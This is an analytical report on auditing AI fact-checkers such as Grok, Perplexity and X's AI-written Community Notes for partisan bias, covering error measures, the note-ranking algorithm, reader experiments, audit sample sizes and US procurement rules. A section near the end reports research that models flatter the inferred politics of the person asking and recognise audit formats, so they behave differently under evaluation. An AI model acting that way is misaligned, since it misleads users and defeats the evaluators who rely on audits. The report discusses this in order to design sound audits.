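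On a six-point scale, an auditor can measure the direction of each error by numbering the ratings from 1 (Pants on Fire) to 6 (True):

signed error = model's rating − PolitiFact's rating

A negative average means the model is harsher than PolitiFact, and a positive one means it is more lenient. Comparing the parties' averages directly would be a mistake. A model that answered "Half True" (4) to everything would score +2 on every False claim and −2 on every True one. If Republicans had more of the False ratings, the model would seem to favour them, even though it had ignored both the speakers and the claims. Any model that makes many random errors will show some of this effect, because errors can only raise the rating of a Pants on Fire claim and can only lower that of a True one.

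The comparison should therefore cover claims to which PolitiFact gave the same rating:

P(model's rating | PolitiFact's rating, Republican) = P(model's rating | PolitiFact's rating, Democrat)

With 300 claims from each party that fact-checkers gave the same rating, an auditor could measure the gap between parties in how often the model calls claims false to within about eight percentage points. Detecting smaller gaps would require more claims or combining several ratings.

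### How agreement passes on an outlet's lean

All these error rates rest on the assumption that PolitiFact is correct. Suppose it rates 10 out of 100 Republican claims one step too harshly and all 100 Democratic claims correctly. A model that copies PolitiFact would score 100%, while a model that rates every claim correctly would score 95%, and all ten of its apparent errors would favour Republicans. An auditor using these scores would prefer the model that copies PolitiFact's bias and wrongly conclude that the accurate model favours Republicans. If PolitiFact were too lenient on Republicans instead, the accurate model would seem biased against them.

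The evidence on whether PolitiFact is even-handed does not settle which of these situations is closer to the truth, or whether either applies. A model that never trained on an outlet's ratings can still pick up the outlet's lean through retrieval, as when GPT-4o Search looks up PolitiFact's article and repeats its rating.

An auditor can partly test whether a model has learned one outlet's way of grading by using claims on which two outlets disagree, as PolitiFact and The Washington Post did in Lim's comparison. If a model without access to either outlet's article matched PolitiFact's verdicts on nearly all of these claims, it would probably have learned PolitiFact's way of grading. The auditor would still need someone to examine the claims afresh, because PolitiFact might have been right more often.

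## Fact-checking bots on X and their effect on readers

On X, ordinary users choose which claims to check, whereas journalists or researchers chose nearly all the claims in the studies above. Anyone who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply and ask "is this true?", and the bot answers publicly below. The AI search company Perplexity has a similar bot. Since September 2025, X has also allowed AI systems to write Community Notes, the corrections that appear under a post once enough users with differing views approve them.

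### Who asks, and about whom

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, is the largest study of users' requests for fact-checks from bots on X. It covers 1,671,841 English-language requests sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. A September 2026 revision, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*, gives the number of requests as 1,555,275.

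People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of volunteers had done in earlier studies.

This partisan gap in ratings doesn't show that the bots are biased. Republicans' posts may be false more often, and users choose which posts the bots rate. They may ask about an opponent's post to expose it and about an ally's post for reassurance.

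Suppose the two parties' posts are equally accurate and the bots never make a mistake. When people ask about their own side's posts, 30% of those posts are false. When they ask about the other side's, 60% are false. Everyone asks about both sides equally often, but Republicans send 70% of the requests to Grok and Democrats send 70% of the requests to Perplexity. The bots would then give these ratings:

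| | Republicans' posts rated inaccurate | Democrats' posts rated inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 39% | 51% |
| Perplexity | 51% | 39% |

In the example, each bot appears harsher toward the party that fewer of its users support. The real bots both rated Republicans' posts worse, even though their users lean in opposite directions, so this kind of selection cannot fully explain the gap. A left-leaning design in both bots is also an unlikely explanation, since *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* describes Grok as explicitly configured to be "not woke".

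Two explanations remain plausible. Republicans' questioned posts may have been false more often, either because Republicans posted more falsehoods or because users on both sides tended not to question Republicans' accurate posts. Or both models may lean the same way politically, despite Grok's configuration, because they are trained on much of the same text and search many of the same web pages.

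The result can also depend on whether researchers count posts or requests. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, the share that Grok rated true was 51.4% when each post counted once and 46.9% when each request did, which suggests that false posts drew slightly more questions. One false post by a famous politician could attract hundreds of requests and change a party's total by itself.

### How often the bots are right

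Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both bots rated. On another 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false, so the verdict a user received depended on which bot they tagged. The remaining third were milder differences, presumably cases where at least one bot gave a mixed or uncertain answer.

The researchers also had human fact-checkers rate 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, both significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the humans themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the humans more often than the bot did, at rates not significantly different from 64.0%. Testing only those versions would have overestimated how often the bot people were using agreed with human fact-checkers.

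The shortfall may be smaller than those figures suggest. According to Wack and Warren, the September 2026 revision uses 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers, and reports rates of 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the humans. The new Grok figure is for a named model and the old one was for the bot's replies, so the two may not be comparable. But the human figure also fell by almost five points. That is unsurprising, because a rate measured on 100 posts can be off by about nine points by chance. None of these overall rates shows whether the mistakes fell mainly on one party.

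### What people doubt

Users ask the bots to check a very different mix of claims from the one that fact-checkers publish. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of certain common requests to Grok, such as "is this true", from January and February 2026. After they dropped deleted posts and replies within conversations, 29,294 posts remained. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

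Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true among those on which it gave a true or false verdict. The figure was 52.0% for posts about politics and government. Only 8% of the verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true". Wisconsin Watch was the exception among the professionals. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 73.7% of its answers were yes.

The 51.4% true share depends on Grok's own verdicts, and Grok could be rating too many posts true. Wack and Warren therefore had Perplexity's search model rate a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of Grok's "false" verdicts, and using Perplexity's verdicts instead gave a true share of 50.2%. Some users also tag Grok to mock the person who posted, and Claude classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding these requests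 raised the true share only to 53.2%.

Because so many questioned posts appear to be true, wrong flags are a much larger problem on X than in tests on PolitiFact's claims. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of true claims would make eight such errors in 1,000 claims with the professional fact-checkers' mix of true and false, but about 51 with the mix Grok receives. A model that is too harsh on one party's true claims would therefore do little visible harm on the professionals' mix and a good deal on Grok's.

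Readers often cannot check Grok's reasoning. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

### How X decides which notes to display

Grok's answer appears whether or not anyone agrees with it. A Community Note has to win approval first. Contributors rate each proposed note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then looks for notes that people approve of even though they usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the central equation, which predicts the rating that each person will give each note:

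predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Raters don't have to state a party, but their viewpoint scores line up closely with politics, negative for those who rate like the left and positive for those who rate like the right. The last term accounts for approval that comes from a rater sharing the note's viewpoint. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several other checks.

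Suppose the average is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and half have a viewpoint of +1 (the right) and half −1 (the left). All raters on the right rate the first note helpful, and all on the left rate it unhelpful. The equation gives this note a helpfulness score of 0.3 and a viewpoint score of 0.5, so it fails on both counts. A second note gets an average rating of 0.8 from each side. Its helpfulness score is 0.6 and its viewpoint score is 0, so it can appear.

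The second note can't appear immediately, though, because the software lowers the score of a note with few ratings. It multiplies the score by roughly k / (k + 9), where k is the number of ratings. That note would score 0.32 after ten ratings and reach 0.40 only after 18. Laprevotte reports that about 9% of notes become public, on average 26 hours after the post.

This procedure protects both parties from notes that only their opponents like. But it measures approval rather than accuracy, so an accurate note that one side rejects will stay hidden. If one party's supporters were less willing to accept accurate corrections, that party's false posts would carry fewer notes than the other party's.

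Under its rules, X never publicly displays a note that defends a post as accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on 1,557 of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. A politician whose true statement is doubted can, however, get a
favourable answer from Grok.

### A field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. The system took posts that users had flagged as potentially misleading. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether each post needed a note. It declined 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on posts from the same sample, using 108,169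 ratings from 42,521 people.

They report that raters across the political spectrum rated the AI's notes higher than the human ones, though the size of the advantage varied widely. The table gives the average ratings estimated by one of their statistical models, which accounts for differences among notes and among raters.

| Raters | Human-written notes | AI-written notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
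| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

The advantage among right-leaning raters is probably too small to distinguish from zero. Li and Bakker's main model treats a rater's viewpoint, f, as a continuous number and gives this equation:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

By this equation, the advantage disappears at about −1.0 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and people further to the right would prefer the human notes. The equation forces the ratings onto a smooth curve, so it may be unreliable for people with extreme views, but in both models the AI's notes appealed less to the right.

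Li and Bakker did not test why, but right-leaning raters may have distrusted the AI label or the sources. The system was instructed to cite sources from across the political spectrum, yet 7.7% of its notes cited Reuters and 4.2% the BBC, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% of the human notes. The human writers most often cited other posts on X. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets, rated the AI's sources as somewhat more reliable than the humans', but it had ratings for only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the humans'.

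Although the AI's notes were rated better, X displayed only 13.1% of them, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough people had flagged it, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored higher on average (0.21, compared with 0.18), and the shares that X would have displayed no longer differed significantly.

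The AI's clearest weakness was choosing which posts needed a note. People who found fault with a note could give the reason that the post hadn't needed one. On posts with both AI and human notes, they gave this reason in 36.6% of cases for the AI's notes and 25.7% for the human ones. Often the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. If one party's supporters posted more jokes and exaggeration, they would receive more unnecessary corrections, much as truth-bot penalises politicians who talk in superlatives by reading them literally.

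All these ratings measure whether people found a note helpful. Li and Bakker did not have experts check whether the notes were accurate.

### How many notes the bots write

Estimates of the bots' share vary widely, mostly because the share grew fast and people counted different things. The table lists the available figures in order.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of notes shown publicly | Source |
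|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | The Community Writer alone | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

Columbia Journalism Review covers the news media, and Indicator covers online deception. The last row comes from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by the system's designers, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026). They work for SpaceXAI, which runs X and makes Grok. The Community Writer is the company's own bot, and it wrote 41% of all notes proposed that month. Indicator had already reported in a May 2026 headline, cited by Li and Bakker, that eight bots wrote half of X's notes.

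The claim that bots write half the notes is therefore correct for the notes that readers see. The 52% covers only one bot, so the total for all AI writers in June must have been at least that high. The designers have an interest in reporting success, but X publishes every note and rating, so outsiders can check the count.

The Community Writer changes who selects posts for correction. It draws on lists of posts that X compiles from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as replies asking "@grok is this true?". A model then predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note. Versions of Grok research the post and draft up to three notes each, and other models choose a draft and reject weak ones. Another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to be approved.

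Some of these steps could affect the parties differently. The model that predicts which posts will get notes uses the author's history, including how many notes they have received. Early differences in who received notes could therefore grow, as with PolitiFact's extra attention to repeat offenders. Users' requests could pass on a second imbalance, because supporters of both parties asked the bots more often about Republicans' posts. *Request a Note* (2025) found significant partisan differences between the posts for which people requested notes and the posts that received them.

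The system also favours posts on which people are likely to agree. This is efficient, because the Community Writer produced 52% of the displayed notes from 22% of the ratings. But when the parties' supporters disagree about the facts, a bot trained to predict approval will probably skip the post or delete its note, so it may correct the most partisan falsehoods least.

Miller and colleagues argue that the bots add to human effort instead of replacing it. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones. The designers take the 42% to mean that people saw no need to propose an alternative. It could also mean that people write less once a bot has already proposed a note. The Community Writer was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts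 where it competed with another writer.

There is some evidence that Grok's launch in March 2025 reduced activity on Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected earlier Community Notes trends forward from the launch. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the next three months. The projection was the only comparison, so other changes on X during those months could have contributed.

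### Whether readers believe the verdicts

A biased or mistaken verdict does more harm if readers trust it. *@Grok Is This True?* includes a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Two bots could therefore give identical verdicts and still correct Republicans' and Democrats' beliefs to different degrees.

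*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* also tested how readers respond when the bot has a political slant. Its left-leaning and right-leaning bots ran on GPT-5.1, searched only their own side's outlets, and followed instructions to reflect that side's principles. Participants were not told that the bots were liberal or conservative, but saw examples of the outlets each would use, and coloured badges marked each source's lean.

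In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed four headlines with one bot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose which bot to use. In both experiments, trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the bot's politics differed from the participant's. A bot that seemed politically distant was less effective only when it confirmed a true headline that also came from the other side. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics made no difference.

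Participants also changed their minds when the bot was wrong or could not reach a verdict. This is the most important result for partisan bias, because it means that a bot's errors affect what readers believe. If a bot rejected one party's true claims more often than the other's, readers from both parties would probably come to trust those claims less.

These experiments compared each person's first and second ratings of the same headline, so some of the change may reflect participants guessing what the researchers wanted. Such guessing is less likely to explain the difference between true and false headlines, since nobody told the participants which were which.

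In an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain. The newer bots can search the web, which may be why they helped readers more, but readers are still misled when the bots are wrong.

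Studies disagree about whether readers care that a fact-check comes from an AI. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still persuaded readers who knew AI was involved. A two-country experiment reported by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) found that AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives reacted about equally to both.

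Hegemann found a more favourable result among Republicans, who saw invented posts from fellow Republicans containing real statements by Donald Trump. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), AI fact-checks reduced their willingness to engage with misleading posts more than the other methods did. Hegemann's result concerns engagement, however, whereas the Colorado result concerns belief. After a bot rejects a Trump statement, a Republican might decide not to share it but still believe it.

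### What live data and experiments can each establish

Live data show how people use these systems when no researcher is directing them, including that Republicans prefer Grok and that people question true posts about as often as false ones. They also capture timing. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok usually answered in about a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a displayed note, so for most of them Grok's answer was the only verdict available on X.

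Researchers can seldom tell from live data what caused a difference. Each post has one author, so they cannot observe how Grok would have rated the same post from a member of the other party. They also cannot see whether the person who asked Grok believed the answer. An experiment can attribute the same claim to different speakers, or give one group of readers a correct verdict and another group a wrong one.

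Experiments get this control partly by making people read the verdict. Participants in the chatbot studies had to discuss every headline with the bot at least once. On X, people choose whether to ask, and Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 169,137 exchanges which found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences. A bot that changes minds in an experiment may therefore have little effect on public opinion about a party, unless its answers also influence more visible corrections. That already happens to some extent, since 2.6% of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok.

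## How to audit a whole pipeline

An outsider can audit a fact-checking pipeline without seeing inside its models. They need transcripts, a way to run the software (or a full public record of what it did), and people to label claims, which is the largest expense.

### Fixing the criterion in advance

Before running anything, the auditor should write down which of the four criteria for even-handed treatment the pipeline has to meet and how large a gap counts as failure. For a site that publishes ratings without human review, the rule might be that the parties' wrong-flag rates must be within five percentage points of each other. An auditor who chooses after seeing the results can nearly always find a criterion that supports the verdict they prefer, whether pass or fail.

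The plan should also specify the model versions, the number of runs and how to treat claims rated "Unverifiable". If the auditor publishes the plan with a date, critics can check that nothing changed later.

A small audit will usually find no gap, so finding none doesn't show that there isn't one. The pipeline should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. With a five-point margin, a measured gap of two points with an interval from −4 to 8 would not pass, because the interval extends beyond five.

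### Choosing the speeches

The auditor should match speeches by office, occasion and topic. For example, a Republican governor's annual address can be compared with a Democratic governor's from the same year, or two candidates' answers to the same debate question with each other. A president's address and the opposition's reply are a poor match because only the president has a government's record to boast about. One speaker can also dominate a party's total, as Trump does in several of the datasets above. The auditor should therefore cap each speaker's share and report the results with and without the most frequent speaker.

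If a tool handles immigration badly and one party talks about immigration more, matching speeches by topic hides much of the harm to that party. An unmatched random sample of each party's speeches would show it. Unmatched samples are better for measuring how the tool affects each party in practice, though matched samples are better for finding the cause of a gap.

Outside two-party systems, an auditor can compare governing and opposition politicians. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) did this to test which politicians' posts language models support. They collected 108,125 posts on X by 216 politicians and ended with 100 from each side in 23 countries. Their filters suited a study of opinions but would be risky in an audit of fact-checking. They dropped every post with a link, which would remove the politicians' best-sourced claims. They also used a small model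 to keep only controversial posts, and in a test it found just 65% of the posts that people had called controversial. If it missed more of one side's posts, the sample would be skewed.

### Labelling what the pipeline rejected

The auditor needs every sentence the pipeline discarded and the stage at which it discarded each one. truth-bot already publishes its excluded sentences, so an outsider could start with those.

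A panel with equal numbers from each side of politics should then label the claims. Its members should see each sentence with its neighbours, the date and the country, but not the speaker's name. They answer three questions:

1. Could evidence show whether this is true?
2. Would it matter to the public if it were false?
3. Is it true?

Different people should answer the second and third questions, since someone who has just found a claim to be false may think it more important. The people judging truth should gather their own evidence, because using the pipeline's documents would reproduce any slant in its search. The auditor should keep each person's answers, not just the majority answer, and ask everyone at the end to guess the speaker's party. If most guesses are right, the blinding has partly failed, and the auditor should check whether people were more lenient toward speakers they thought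 were on their own side.

Researching every rejected sentence is impractical, but auditors can research a random sample to estimate how many false claims the selector missed. In this made-up example, the pipeline selects the same number of claims from each party, and the panel finds the same number of false claims from each.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
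| Claims the pipeline selected | 150 | 150 |
| False claims among those selected | 60 | 60 |
| False claims in a random 200 of the 850 rejected | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated false claims among all 850 rejected | 85 | 170 |
| Share of the party's false claims selected | 60 of 145 (41%) | 60 of 230 (26%) |

An audit of only the selected claims would find no difference. However, sampling error alone gives the estimates a range of about 33% to 55% for A and 22% to 33% for B, so a real audit would need a larger sample of rejected claims.

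### How many sentences and claims

To compare two rates, such as the shares of each party's sentences that the pipeline selects, the auditor can use the standard formula:

n per party = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For selection rates of 3% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 sentences per party.

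That figure assumes that each sentence is independent, but sentences from one speech resemble each other. A speech full of statistics will have many selected sentences, and a eulogy will have almost none. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of sentences taken from each speech and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than any two sentences) to 1 (identical). Even a ρ of 0.01 matters. With 300 sentences from each speech, the multiplier is 3.99, and the audit needs about 21,100 sentences from 71 speeches per party. With 50 random sentences from each speech, it is 1.49, and the audit needs about 7,900 sentences from 158 speeches.

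Measuring selection rates requires no human labels, so an auditor can easily add sentences but may run short of comparable speeches. Presidents give too few major addresses for an audit of this size, but governors and members of Congress give plenty. When people have to label the sentences, the budget is better spent on a few sentences from each of many speeches.

Measuring error rates takes fewer claims, but someone has to establish whether each claim is true. The table applies the same formula to error rates and adds two swap tests. Its figures do not account for clustering.

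| Difference to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Selection rates of 3% and 4% | 5,300 sentences per party |
| Wrong-flag rates of 10% and 15% | 680 true claims per party |
| Catch rates of 80% and 70% | 290 false claims per party |
| Net shift of one point when 2% of swapped pairs change verdict | 1,570 pairs |
| Net shift of one point when 10% of swapped pairs change verdict | 7,840 pairs |

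If 20% of checkable claims are false, finding 290 false claims per party means researching about 1,450 claims for each. A university team could do that much research, but most volunteers could not.

### Swap tests and repeated runs

A swap test compares each claim with itself, so only the pairs whose verdicts change are informative. If d is the share of pairs that change and g is the net shift towards "False" for one party, then

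number of pairs = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

With d = 0.02 and g = 0.01, this gives about 1,570 pairs. Only about 31 verdicts would change, roughly three in one direction for every one in the other.

The 2% is realistic for a steady model like the one in AlDahoul and Zaki's experiment on jobs, but the models in the experiment on gender changed their verdicts far more often. An unstable model requires much more testing, as the last row of the table shows.

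The auditor can run each version five times and compare the majority verdicts, which removes much of the random variation. If the tool runs only once in public use, the auditor should also report a single-run score, because a politician's claims are judged on a single run. The auditor should include some pairs of identical versions to measure how often verdicts differ by chance. The audit should also avoid the three mistakes in AlDahoul and Zaki's early work.

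What the audit tests also depends on when the auditor swaps the party label. If the auditor swaps it after the search and keeps the same documents in both versions, the audit tests only the verdict stage. Swapping it before the software writes its search queries also shows whether the label changes the evidence the software finds.

### How a lean builds up

Errors compound from stage to stage, so small gaps can produce a large one. In this made-up example, each percentage is a share of the false claims that reached that stage.

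| Stage | Party A | Party B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised as checkable | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |
| Selected as important | 40% | 35% | 1.14 |
| Enough evidence found | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |
| Rated false | 80% | 76% | 1.05 |
| All four stages together | 26% | 19% | 1.35 |

No stage has a gap of more than five points, and a small audit might find none of the gaps statistically significant. Yet A's false claims are 35% more likely than B's to end in a "False" rating. The auditor should therefore test the final output as well as each stage, and repeat the calculation for true claims that the pipeline wrongly rates false.

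To find the source of a gap, the auditor can replace one stage at a time with the panel's decisions. If the gap nearly disappears when the panel chooses the claims, the selector causes most of it. The test is useful even when the final gap is zero, because a selector that picks too many of A's false claims can cancel out a verdict model that rates A's claims too leniently. A developer who later fixed only one would create a visible bias.

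### When the model adapts to the auditor

Language models tend to give the answers a person seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. An audit could measure this tendency along with the model's own lean. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models from five developers on common questionnaires for measuring political bias. All six leaned left when given no information about who was asking.

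The main test used 500 Pew Research Center survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had differed most. The researchers introduced each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". They then measured how closely the models' answers matched those of each party's supporters.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' |
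|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the conservative sentence brought answers 0.081 closer to Republicans', while the progressive one brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats', a reported eightfold difference. The direction of the difference is well supported because it appeared in all six models and held in repeated runs. The eightfold figure is less reliable because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive sentence brought answers no closer to Democrats'.

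This is partly because models that already side with Democrats on three quarters of the questions have little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the models respond as if the asker leans left unless the prompt indicates otherwise. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on each of the 30 most partisan questions. The models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when the prompt gave no identity, 87% when the asker was progressive, and 19% when the asker was conservative.

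Another of their results fits this less well. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, but on average the models placed that person at 3.9, almost exactly in the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The models may have been guessing the answer a survey usually gets rather than the politics of the person asking.

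Törnberg and Schimmel also note that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign of accommodation. But the six models end up in roughly similar places, so those that start further left have to move further. A model could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer in that role. The researchers accept that this probably explains some, but not all, of the shift.

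All of these questions asked for opinions. We don't know whether verdicts on facts shift in the same way, but they would probably shift less when the evidence is clear.

The simplest protection is to audit the product exactly as the public uses it, with its own prompts and ordinary requests. Multiple-choice questions can reveal an audit, since 91% of the models' descriptions of who was asking cited the format as a clue. In this experiment, adding a sentence that introduced the asker as a university AI researcher made little difference. It moved each model's share by no more than five points, perhaps because the models were already responding as if to a similar asker.

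If a chatbot can pick up its user's politics, the auditor should repeat the swap test with an asker from each party and one with no stated politics. Suppose a bot rates Democrats' claims false four points more often when a Republican asks, and Republicans' claims false four points more often when a Democrat asks. The gap averages zero across the two users, but both get slanted ratings. Törnberg and Schimmel likewise recommend reporting how much results change with the asker, alongside the baseline. truth-bot's verdict prompts don't mention a user, so this problem would arise mostly if an auditor rewrote them.

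### Hiding the speaker's name

Developers rely on several safeguards against partisan bias, but there is little direct evidence on how well any of them works in a political fact-checker. An auditor can test each one by switching it off and running the audit again.

Hiding the speaker's name is an easy way to keep a model's bias against a politician from lowering its ratings, but the wording of a claim can still identify the speaker. Truth-bot makes this more likely by prompting its models to judge each claim as of the date it was spoken. A date next to the words "my administration" leaves little doubt about which president is speaking. News articles in the evidence pack may also name the speaker.

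The auditor can measure the leak by giving a separate model exactly what the verdict model sees and asking it to name the speaker's party. High accuracy shows that the clues are available, but not that they change verdicts. To test that, the auditor can remove the clues from a randomly chosen half of the claims, have the panel confirm that the meaning is the same, and compare the verdicts on the two halves. The speaker's name also helps a model interpret some claims, as noted earlier.

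### Mixing models from different vendors

Models from different companies make some different mistakes, and a vote among them removes many of these. But the models may share a political lean, which a vote wouldn't remove. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left on every questionnaire. The questionnaires covered matters of opinion, so this doesn't prove a shared lean on facts, but it makes one more plausible.

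A calculation shows what voting does to a shared lean. Suppose each of three models wrongly flags 10% of party A's true claims and 15% of party B's, and their mistakes are otherwise independent. If each model wrongly flags a share p, a majority vote does so for

3p² − 2p³

of the claims. That is 2.8% for A and 6.1% for B. Both parties are better off, and the gap falls from 5 points to 3.3. But B's true claims are now more than twice as likely as A's to get a wrong flag, compared with one and a half times as likely before. If the models all make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing. The auditor should therefore run each model alone and record how often they are wrong together, separately for each party.

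### Balancing the verdict counts

A publisher could also aim for similar numbers of "False" ratings for each party. This target is hard to defend, for reasons given earlier, but the case for it is stronger than it looks because appearing biased is harmful in itself.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favoured the other party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among participants who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who did. The model had the same instructions in both groups. The warned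 participants also wrote and argued more.

So a fact-checker that looks partisan may correct fewer people, even if every verdict is right. The experiment did not test whether equal counts would win those people back. Checking equal random samples of each party's claims is more defensible, because the publisher equalizes how much it checks each party without adjusting the verdicts.

### Human review

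Editors can catch jokes that a model took literally, and a named person can answer for the result. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) summarises interviews with 29 fact-checkers, who valued AI's speed but worried about its biases and its weak grasp of context. The interviewers recommend combining AI tools, volunteers' notes and professionals.

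Reviewers usually see only what the software sends them, so an editor who approves "False" ratings before publication can remove wrong flags but will never see the falsehoods that the selector missed. Reviewers can also add their own bias. Suppose a pipeline wrongly flags 10% of each party's true claims, and an editor catches 70% of the mistakes about party A but only 30% of those about party B. The published wrong-flag rates are then 3% for party A and 7% for party B, although the software's error rate was the same for both.

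An auditor can test whether editors correct the model's errors equally often for each party by adding claims the panel has already rated, without telling the editors which ones they are. To see whether editors judge claims for themselves or just approve the model's verdicts, the auditor can hide those verdicts for a random half of the claims.

### What US federal rules require

The US federal rules described here apply to what the government buys, and none of them requires a public fact-checking tool to pass this kind of audit.

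President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, so the order would apply to a tool like truth-bot only if an agency bought it.

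The word "intentionally" limits what an audit could prove under the neutrality principle, because an audit can measure whether a model treats parties differently but not whether anyone meant it to. Wrong verdicts might be easier to challenge under the truth-seeking principle.

A memo of 11 December 2025 by the director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies that think they need more may request further items, including the results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics. The memo sets no measure of bias and no pass mark, and its requirements are weaker than Reuters reported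 when it said vendors would have to measure political bias.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, fairly objects that vendors can evaluate themselves, since nothing in the memo requires an outside auditor. Its objection that existing contracts get a "free pass" is a little too strong, because the memo directs agencies to amend them where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

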